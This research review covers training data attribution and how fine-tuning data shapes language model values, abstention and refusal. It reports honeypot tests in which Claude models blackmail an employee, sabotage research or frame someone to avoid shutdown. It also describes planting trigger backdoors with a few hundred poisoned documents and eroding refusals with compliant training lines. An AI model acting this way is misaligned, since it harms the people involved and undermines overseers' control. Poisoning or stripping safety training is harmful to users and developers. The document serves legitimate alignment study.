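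In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer usually complies and the rejected one refuses. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of these pairs are mislabelled, but some of those judgements depend on the reader's standards. For example, one pair concerns a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some people would want an assistant to write and others would not. In a pair at the bottom of the ranking, the preferred answer refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Fewer people would defend that refusal, but swapping labels to make a model stricter could teach it to refuse more requests like this. Removing pairs and swapping their labels both made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

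### When a high score doesn't change behaviour

Text can activate a trait strongly without teaching the model to behave that way. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the ranking predicted the change inside the model much better than the change in behaviour. For 21 of 23 features, training on the 1,000 documents that activated a feature most increased its activation on test questions. But the villain stories they found on the web did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers turned the stories into answers to matching requests.

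This kind of filtering has not worked on political leanings so far. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested it on a liberal lean, presenting both sides, and friendliness towards the Chinese government. For each behaviour, the researchers had a model write answers strongly showing the behaviour and answers showing its opposite, then fitted a direction to separate the two sets. They scored 25,000 SFT examples against this direction, removed the top 10% and trained again. The leanings fell no more than after removing examples at random. Ranking the examples by EK-FAC, changes in activations or a language model judge worked no better. Of the seven behaviours they tested, filtering had a clear effect only on refusal.

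The direction may have been sound. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned these leanings before SFT, as part of how an assistant talks, and that almost any SFT data would bring them out. If so, ranking the SFT examples could not reveal the cause. It is much easier to remove malicious opinions from a dataset in which half the examples are malicious.

### Traits that nobody thought to name

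For all of these rankings, researchers first chose a trait. Xiao and Aranguri knew what to look for because they had already noticed the odd compliance in real conversations. For values, researchers must also decide which views belong to a single trait. A direction built from answers for and against immigration could miss examples that change a model's views on farming, while researchers who build a direction for "liberal" answers assume that views on the two topics go together.

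*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the data instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the answers in each preference pair into features, groups features that tend to occur together, and finds the groups that are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. The method predicts that DPO will strengthen these groups. On Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after training. Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt explained 58%. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures measure how well the method predicts changes on requests similar to those in the training data.

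The results include changes in behaviour that a general test for a named trait would have missed. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, reports that flattery barely changed overall after DPO, but the model began to praise users who sent it nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. The model also included more web links, almost all of them invented, in answers on sensitive subjects, and wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in a crude comic genre that it had previously declined to write.

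Even without a named trait, someone still has to interpret the groups and decide which changes are unwanted. Bhalla and colleagues use a language model to describe each group and then read examples themselves. Being able to predict an unwanted change also doesn't mean being able to fix it. The researchers' interventions only partly reduced the invented links and did not fully remove the flattery about physics.

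## Deleting, repeating or rewriting the influential examples

Luo and colleagues compared deleting the most influential training examples, doubling their weight and rewriting their answers. They measured the effect on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers made the model abstain more or less often, as the researchers chose.

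The study measured willingness to answer rather than stance, but the two overlap. For example, one of the 300 questions used to compute influence was which sports jersey design is the most iconic, and declining to pick one is close to what Bhatia and colleagues counted as a neutral stance.

### Alice's social security number

Luo and colleagues used 64,000 training examples from Tülu 3, a general SFT mixture. For each of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC and took the top and bottom 1,600 (2.5% each). Training on the top examples should make the model more likely to abstain, and training on the bottom ones should make it less likely.

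One top example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal on the grounds that Alice is fictional. One bottom example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", followed by an answer that compares them.

Rewriting keeps the question and replaces the answer with a stock sentence. The researchers used 80 different refusals to encourage abstention and 20 lines such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" to discourage it. Pairing that line with the question about Alice teaches the model to go along with a request it can't fulfil.

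They trained a new model on each altered data set, always starting from the same base model and keeping the examples in the same order. They also altered randomly chosen examples and trained models on those data sets in the same way. The table shows recall after they rewrote examples to encourage abstention. Recall is the share of unanswerable test questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Unaltered data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
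|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples raised recall by 7 to 21 percentage points, while rewriting random ones raised it by 0 to 5. Replacing the answers with stock compliant ones lowered recall, and the drop was larger for influential examples than for random ones.

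Deleting or doubling the influential examples did not reliably work better than deleting or doubling random ones. Deleting the top-ranked examples and doubling the bottom-ranked ones should both weaken abstention, but in several cases they strengthened it. Other weights, and selections of between 1.25% and 5% of the data, produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting generally had a larger effect when more examples were rewritten.

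Models trained on the rewritten examples also abstained more often when they should have answered. In Qwen3.5-2B, rewriting the bottom examples lowered the share of abstentions that were justified from 75% to 64%, though rewriting random examples also lowered it, to 67%. Recall improved most for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the main types used to compute influence, and much less for subjective questions, the type closest to stance.

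### The present answer and a new one

The influence formula helps explain why rewriting can do more than deletion. Write I(x, y) for the influence of an example with prompt x and answer y on the behaviour f, and N for the number of examples. Deleting the example should change f by −I(x, y)/N, and doubling its weight should change f by the same amount in the other direction. Replacing y with a new answer y′ removes one example and adds another, so the predicted change is

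[I(x, y′) − I(x, y)]/N.

The effect of deleting or doubling an example depends only on the influence of its current answer. The effect of rewriting the answer also depends on the new answer, which may have a low probability under the model and a large influence even if the current answer has almost none.

The ten-answer example, in which the probability of "support" starts at 0.8, shows the difference.

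| | One "support" answer | One "oppose" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| Counted twice | 0.818 | 0.727 |
| Rewritten as the opposite answer | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Deleting a "support" answer moves the probability by about 2 points. Rewriting either a "support" or an "oppose" answer moves it by 10 points, even though the two differ fourfold in influence. The most influential answers are therefore not necessarily the ones that would move the probability most if rewritten.

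In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the influence ranking still worked well for choosing which examples to rewrite, probably because a large score, whether positive or negative, indicates that a prompt is relevant. When they ranked OLMo2-1B's examples by the absolute value of the score, rewriting them to encourage abstention worked about as well as with the ordinary ranking. Examples from both ends of the ranking also activated an internal direction for unanswerable questions more strongly than the average example did.

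Selecting the examples that most activated this direction worked well for discouraging abstention but did little to encourage it. Many of those examples probably abstained already, like the answer about Alice, so replacing one refusal with another taught the model little. The researchers also tried ranking examples by loss, gradient length and several other gradient scores, but most of these gave results much closer to those of random selection. The loss on the current answer therefore seems a poor guide to how much a new answer would change the model.

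The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to have a language model read the 64,000 examples and pick out unanswerable questions with confident answers. This would require no gradients. Without testing it, it is unclear how much influence scores add to reading the data.

The rankings carried over between models better than they did for bad career advice. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. When the researchers trained the other three models, rewriting examples chosen with the smallest model generally still worked better than rewriting random ones. Unanswerable questions, like toxic text, are probably easier to pick out of a general mixture than bad career advice is.

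### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, one of the tests, the model trained on unaltered data scored 84% (higher is safer). Putting compliant lines into the top examples lowered the score to 42%, compared with 63% for random examples. Deleting the top examples or doubling their weight left the score at about 82%.

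The choice of examples didn't always matter this much. On harmful requests from another test, WildJailbreak, compliant lines lowered the score from 79% to 33% when they were in the top examples, 35% in random ones and 47% in the bottom ones. Some 1,600 promises to comply seem to lower the score a lot whichever examples contain them.

Adding refusals to the top examples raised the WildJailbreak score to 88% but lowered the score on XSTest, a test for excessive caution, from 52% to 25%. The paper attributes this drop to refusals of harmless requests. But adding compliant lines to the same examples also lowered the XSTest score to 25%, and a model that complies more shouldn't refuse more harmless requests. The XSTest score may combine different kinds of error.

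### Objections from 2022 and 2024

Researchers had doubted influence scores for years before this result. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* divides the gap between influence estimates and the results of actual retraining into five parts. Three arise because the estimate measures something other than the effect of retraining. It starts from the finished model, penalizes movement away from that model, and leaves out the further learning that an incompletely trained model would do anyway.

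The other two parts are calculation errors. One comes from treating the model's response as linear, and the other from approximating the inverse Hessian. In most of the networks tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the differences in the question, so a better approximation of the Hessian would have done little to make the scores match retraining.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones, then checked whether the example ranked highest for a harmful answer was itself harmful. For Llama, three gradient methods ranked a harmful example first 92.5 to 95% of the time when half the data was harmful, but only 0.1 to 7.3% of the time when 8% was harmful, which is no better than chance. For an answer about insider trading, the methods selected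 harmless examples about recycling paper and linear regression. A simple comparison of the model's internal activations still found a harmful example 97.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. They did not test EK-FAC, so the figures don't apply directly to it. Their results are still a reason for caution when studying values, because examples that express a given opinion usually make up much less than 8% of an SFT mixture.

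### Chance variation between training runs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, because the starting parameters and the order of examples are random. They predict how removing an example would change the whole distribution, rather than predicting one retrained model.

An example can change how much the results vary between training runs without changing their average. Suppose that with the example in the data, every run produces a model that supports a policy with a probability of 0.5, and that without it, the probability is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half. The example's average effect is zero, but the developer can predict the model's stance before training only if the example is included. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression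 task, where removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

They describe tests that remove a single example as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose that abstention recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 2 points (at two standard errors) would take about 8 runs with the examples and 8 without, while detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 3,200 of each. They also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even if the loss has many minima. This gives the scores a better theoretical basis than the original derivation does, but only when they are used to describe many runs.

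Removing examples and retraining takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds and 2,550 training runs of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the effects of removing 50 individual examples from a set of only 1,024.

Randomness can also change which attribution method looks best, so a comparison that uses a single run could easily have favoured a different one. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution scores for the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, using three runs that differed only in their random seed. With one seed, only a score based on the size of the gradient separated the relevant answers from the others better than chance. With another, only a score based on the gradient's direction did, and with the third, both worked. Sampling fresh answers from one of the trained models erased the direction score's success.

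### Optimizers, repeated facts and conflicting rankings

Methods that follow the training run step by step, as MAGIC does, also have errors. Many assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update and carries momentum from earlier steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared its predictions with the effect of leaving an example out of one update. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Alpaca at a very low learning rate, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.33 to 0.67.

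At a learning rate 12 times higher, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. Each prediction is based on a linear approximation of the effect of a small change, and Deng and colleagues found that the resulting error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. MAGIC avoids the optimizer error, but its predictions are still linear, and they became unstable on Brazilek and Dunn's matched passages.

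Attribution methods can also miss more of the true sources when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the true sources that EK-FAC ranked highest fell from 70% to 45%, and the share for TRAK fell from about 90% to below 10%.

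The ordinary loss causes part of the problem. Its gradient on a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact, the token that states it has almost no gradient, so less predictable words dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes this factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

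Removing the factor also removes the advantage the ordinary formula gives surprising examples. In the ten-answer model, every answer would then have a gradient of the same size, even though deleting a rare answer changes the model more than deleting a common one. A score that is good at finding where a model learned something may therefore be worse at predicting the effect of deletion. On an existing set of factual questions, however, the new loss also improved predictions of how retraining would change the model.

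In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores pick out the sentences that teach a model a particular grammatical construction. They trained models with and without the sentences containing the construction, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction. A high-scoring sentence that looks irrelevant may have a real indirect effect, or its score may be wrong. Only retraining can show which.

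The methods also rank examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. Rankings from methods of the same type, such as those that use gradients, agreed moderately. Rankings from different types, such as gradients and word overlap, agreed little, to a degree that depended on the task. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check which rankings were right. A list of the most influential examples for an opinion should therefore come with the name of the method used, and preferably with a second method's list.

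### Why filtering worked on wrong advice

Paulo and colleagues did lower a model's misalignment by deleting influential examples, by about five percentage points. Their experiment differed from Luo and colleagues' in several ways that could explain the different results.

One obvious difference is the share of data removed, 20% against 2.5%. If the effect were proportional, removing 2.5% of the career advice would have lowered misalignment by only 0.6 points. Even if those examples had three times the effect of the average example in the top fifth, the fall would be less than 2 points. Luo and colleagues saw no improvement when they deleted 5%, but that is still a small share. However, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing even 25% of a general SFT mixture rarely did better than random removal.

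The number of runs matters for the same reason. Paulo and colleagues averaged results from 12 models per condition, so they could detect small effects. Luo and colleagues show a range of results for their random selections but describe no repeated runs for the influential ones. Keeping the examples in a fixed order reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it, because changing one update alters every later one. Effects of a point or two, including some in the wrong direction, could be due to chance, but the effects of rewriting were large enough to stand out from the noise.

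Paulo and colleagues also used a contrastive measure of behaviour, which compared harmful answers with harmless answers to the same question. Luo and colleagues used only the probability of refusals, so an example could score high for teaching short sentences or a formal tone. Subtracting the probability of a confident answer to the same question would remove much of this effect. Sindlinger and colleagues do something similar when they subtract a sentence's influence on "The boy hurt herself" from its influence on "The boy hurt himself". But the lack of contrast is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the examples Luo and colleagues selected were clearly related to unanswerable questions. Contrast also wasn't enough to make filtering general SFT data work, since a probe trained to separate opposite kinds of answer failed on most behaviours too.

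The career data consisted entirely of bad advice, while Tülu 3 covers many subjects. Filtering with EK-FAC still worked when Paulo and colleagues made half the advice good, so mixing alone doesn't make the method fail. But in the mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, EK-FAC beat random removal by less than 2 points. Half of each mixture was bad advice, so neither resembles a general data set in which the relevant examples are rare.

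The content of the remaining data may matter more than its variety. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that OLMo 3 began to lean liberal and present both sides even when the researchers trained it only on coding problems, which supports their suspicion that almost any SFT data would produce these behaviours. Refusal, the one behaviour that filtering clearly reduced, did not increase after training on coding alone. A developer could check for this with little compute by first training on an unrelated part of the data, then filtering only if the unwanted behaviour does not appear.

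Rewriting can run into the same problem. In that post's experiments, removing all bold type from the training examples did not reduce the share of OLMo 3's answers that used bold. In Google DeepMind's experiment with confusion about dates, however, replacing Gemini's answers worked and deleting the prompts didn't. Gemini's answers had introduced that fault, whereas OLMo 3 had probably learned to use bold before SFT began.

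To tell these explanations apart, researchers could mix the bad career advice into Tülu 3 at shares of 2%, 10% and 50%, then delete or rewrite the top-ranked examples in a dozen runs each. The same design would work for stances, where the rewritten answers could argue the opposite side. Bhatia and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in their synthetic pairs, and the model moved in the opposite direction. But they swapped every pair, so their result can't show whether changing only the most influential pairs would have been enough.

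## Training intended to give a model chosen values

Developers who want a model to hold a particular value can write training data to teach it that value instead of searching existing data for influential examples. Preference pairs with a wide value gap can reverse a model's stance, and assertive wording can strengthen a preference, but in both cases the test questions covered the same subjects as the training data. Developers usually want a value to hold in situations they didn't think to include in the training data. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different kinds of data and comparing how the copies behave in an unfamiliar situation.

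### Cases like the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran such comparisons on Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, measuring harmful behaviour rather than stance. Their main tests are honeypots, fictional scenarios in which a model working on its own can protect itself or reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, a model that handles email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a way to blackmail him. In the other two, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three scenarios.

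The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the test. Claude generated the scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model resisted the temptation. This training lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then had the model answer with extra instructions, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. In the new answers, the model discussed the ethics of the situation more. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. The results were similar when every data set had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the new answers worked better than the original ones.

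Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. Surprise, meaning how unlikely the model was to produce an answer itself, could also explain some of the difference. Sonnet 4 already resisted almost four times out of five, so it would have written most of the original answers anyway. Answers written under extra instructions are probably less likely once the instructions are gone. Misbehaviour also fell further when the researchers put an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved answers during training. That instruction makes a good answer less likely without changing its reasons, which fits the surprise explanation, but the researchers don't report a comparison of the losses.

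### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In another data set, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a figure, says that operations staff and executives should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots to about 1%, as much as training on the 85 million tokens of cases like the test did.

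To write these conversations, Claude drafted and revised the user's request, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers skipped the revision of the requests, the rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. The rate was 19%, hardly better than before training, when they skipped the rewriting of the answers. Luo and colleagues similarly found that new answers to existing questions had the largest effect on abstention.

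The two kinds of training differed more on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, than on the honeypots. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit, according to Kutasov and colleagues. They report a similar contrast between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Those two models also differ in many other ways.

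The advice data are more similar to the honeypots than they look. To produce them, the researchers told Claude they were worried that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The users in these conversations can typically get what they want by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the model itself faces the same choice in the honeypots. The audit is therefore better evidence than the honeypots that the training taught something general.

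### Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on text that resembles pretraining data, and then used SFT to train them on ordinary conversations. In the first stage, some of the text was invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. The rest was stories about AIs that behave well, and most of these stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

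| Training data | Tokens | Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases like the test, original answers | 30 million | Three honeypots | 22% | 15% |
| Cases like the test, answers that discuss ethics | 85 million | Three honeypots | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million | Three honeypots | 22% | about 1% |
| Constitution documents and some stories | over 300 million | Blackmail only | over 60% | 25% |

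Training on a large set of documents with more emphasis on stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The tests and the starting models differ, so the table doesn't show that documents work worse than advice. The blackmail rate was also still falling when the researchers increased the documents to 350 million tokens.

One set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) portrayed AIs with good "mental health" that set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. Training on stories of the same length about kind humans would also show whether the character has to be an AI.

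Models learned the constitution's content less well from constitution documents converted into questions and answers than from the original documents. The gap between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably learned more than how to recite it.

Training on the constitution documents improved every measure in a shorter version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training for an unrelated or conflicting purpose would be a harder test of whether the values last.

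### How far the training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's earlier safety training covered too little autonomous work, so in the honeypots the model behaved like the AIs in fiction from its pretraining data. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked about Claude's views than when asked about their own. The values seem to be tied partly to a named character and may weaken when the model takes another role.

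In Google DeepMind's experiments on blackmail, however, the behaviour came largely from the model that had written the SFT answers. Both explanations could be right, since the two companies studied different models. Developers need to add data that covers the missing situations if the behaviour comes from pretraining, but they need to replace the SFT answers if those are the source.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. This is a judgement about a whole field of work rather than an experimental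 result, so it doesn't show which kinds of data developers should avoid. It closely fits the result for training on cases like the test. It is harder to reconcile with the audit results for advice and documents, although an audit also covers a limited set of situations.

Other work from Anthropic is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced those faults on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and in audits with longer conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic reports that models generalize better from alignment training if they first learn the content of the document that describes their intended behaviour. However, correcting a known fault is a narrower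 goal than giving a model a character, because a method can reduce deception without changing the model's other values.

### A specific belief or a negative tone

Wu and colleagues trained models on brief reactions to events such as a late bus to test how far a belief spreads when the training data barely mention it. They relied on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a core belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events. If a language model learns a belief in a similar way, training on immediate thoughts alone should change the rest.

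The training data contains about 343 reactions for each of six beliefs, three negative (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and three positive (worthy, lovable, capable). All six sets use the same situations and questions. The questionnaire has 96 other situations, 12 for each of eight levels of Beck's theory. Each situation has one prewritten reply per belief, and the model's choice is the reply with the highest average log-probability per token.

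Wu and colleagues excluded two levels that overlapped with the training questions, which left five untrained ones. In all ten models (1.7 to 70 billion parameters), choices shifted towards the trained belief at all five levels, by 8 to 32 percentage points.

A model that had only become gloomier would also choose "incapable" replies more often. To distinguish this from a change in belief, the researchers looked only at choices with the same tone as the trained belief. If a model trained on "incapable" reactions had learned only a negative tone, it should choose the worthless, unlovable and incapable replies about equally often, and the trained belief should account for a third of its negative choices. Across the ten models, the trained belief accounted for 46 to 52% of choices with its tone, so tone explains only part of the shift.

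Training on "unlovable" reactions was the exception, since it raised the choice of "worthless" replies by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" replies by 9.5. Clinicians who sorted the replies without knowing the intended beliefs also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

Another control trained three models on emotionally neutral replies to the training situations. The models then chose "worthy" replies more often, by 14 to 24 points, which suggests that some apparent gains in a positive value come from fine-tuning itself. Training on "worthy" reactions added a further 5 to 17 points.

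One check weakens the evidence considerably. The researchers measured how probable each reply was after the prompt "Say something." and subtracted that from the reply's score in the questionnaire. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the change was therefore that the model had become more likely to give certain replies in any situation. A firmly held belief could cause this, but so could a preference for certain kinds of sentence.

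The models' behaviour on other tasks is harder to explain by sentence preference. Wu and colleagues correctly predicted that the "incapable" models would answer "I don't know" more often, although the phrase appeared in only 4 of those models' 343 training reactions. It appeared in 5 of the "worthless" reactions, which had a smaller effect. Models trained on "worthless" reactions were less likely to state a need of their own, also as predicted. The pair of beliefs about being loved had no clear effect on behaviour, which the theory did not predict.

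The model was trained in the role of an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, and the trained beliefs weakened outside that role. With no instructions, or with instructions to be a helpful assistant, the shift in beliefs was 44 to 88% of its size in that role. This is a milder version of the problem with Claude's name. Developers who give a model a modest character should also test whether it now withholds answers it could give correctly.

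### Compassion after helpfulness training

Most models go through further training after a developer has added a value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested how that training affects a model's compassion for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh work at CaML, which also produced the studies of animal-welfare writing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that present concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making. They measured the result with ANIMA, a test in which a judge model marks whether an answer meets criteria such as considering the animals' interests or offering less harmful alternatives.

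The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions with compassionate answers. The documents supplied 27 times as many tokens to learn from, so the format may not explain the difference. After further training on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

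Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although the examples had nothing to do with animals. ANIMA therefore seems to partly measure how well a model answers questions in general. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, may also have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. Documents it wrote produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 37 to 38% for documents from two other models.

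Some evidence suggests that the compassion spread beyond animals. Models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. This difference remained after ordinary instruction training.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) then tested whether the subject of the later training matters. The researchers took a Llama model trained on 3,000 compassion documents and trained copies of it on either general requests or coding tasks, using SFT or GRPO.

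| Later training | Examples | ANIMA score (English questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.2% |
| General helpfulness, SFT | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| Coding, SFT | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| General helpfulness, GRPO | 1,500 | 15.4% |
| Coding, GRPO | 1,500 | 30.3% |

Helpfulness SFT removed 24.5 points, or about two fifths of the score, while coding SFT made no significant difference. Seawell and colleagues conclude that coding data preserve a model's earlier values much better than helpfulness data. The results support that comparison, but GRPO training on coding still halved the score. The two GRPO runs also used different reward models, so the difference between their results may not come from the subject.

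Some of the loss probably reflects a decline in general ability. ANIMA includes control questions that test whether a model avoids extending concern to things that can't plausibly feel. A model that had only become less compassionate should do at least as well on these as before. After helpfulness SFT, the score on these questions fell from 56% to 22%, whereas after coding SFT it rose to 78%. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and also that the helpfulness dataset, Dolly, contains noisy and inconsistent answers.

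The score also doesn't directly measure stance. In one question, a farmer is considering culling several hundred wild horses. The model trained on Dolly recommended culling and fencing, and scored 0%. The model trained on coding also listed culling as perhaps the most effective way to reduce numbers quickly, but it mentioned ethical concerns and alternatives such as fertility control, and scored 100%. The two answers hardly differ on whether culling is acceptable, but only the second brings up the animals' interests. A model trained to give short, practical answers might leave those out for reasons of style.

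Results on a broader test of moral reasoning are inconsistent. Seawell and colleagues report that coding SFT beat helpfulness SFT by 25.5 points on 67 English questions. In another evaluation with the same questions, the advantage was 2.8 points and not significant. The evaluations repeated each question a different number of times (five versus three), but that difference seems far too small to explain the gap.

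There is no comparison with a model that received the helpfulness training but no compassion documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary instruction data raised a base model's ANIMA score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. If Dolly has a similar effect, a score of 35.7% would mean that some of the added compassion survived. The two studies used different versions of the test, so the comparison between them is only rough.

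These losses are compatible with the persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found. Kutasov and colleagues used hundreds of millions of tokens of documents, rather than a few thousand documents, and their later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The helpfulness data, by contrast, didn't reward a model for thinking about animals.

### Which examples carry the value

These experiments all compare kinds of data, and none scores the influence of individual examples. The 3 million tokens of advice may work because every conversation contributes a little, or because a few hundred conversations about oversight produce most of the effect. The experiments also did not test whether contested examples have more effect. Almost nobody defends blackmail, and the studies of compassion did not record how groups of people disagree about the questions.

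Wu and colleagues came closest to comparing examples within one data set. They had language models rate how easily a reader could infer the belief from each reaction, then trained on either the easier or the harder half. The harder half produced a shift 4.3 points smaller, but it spread to the untrained levels in the same proportion. Obvious expressions of a belief therefore had somewhat more effect, though they also tended to be more intense. Replacing some reactions with ones expressing a different belief made the result less specific than replacing them with neutral ones did.

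The advice data set is small enough to compute influence scores for. Researchers could write two responses to a honeypot, one that accepts the shutdown and one that threatens Kyle, and rank the training conversations by their influence on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. They could then repeat the ranking for an unrelated scenario from the audit. Conversations that rank high only for the honeypot may teach the model only to pass that test, while those that rank high for both may teach something that applies to other scenarios. To check whether the scores can identify examples that generalize, researchers could train one model on each group and test both on scenarios that weren't used in the ranking.

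## Poisoned and covertly slanted data

Developers take most of their training data from the web and from the outputs of other models. Data poisoning means placing examples in that data to change a model's behaviour without its developer's consent. A few hundred documents can give a model a hidden malfunction. There is less evidence about the effect of poisoning on a model's opinions. Influence scores identify only some of the data responsible for a change.

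### 250 documents at every model size

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data up to that point. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

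The documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase (the trigger). A poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

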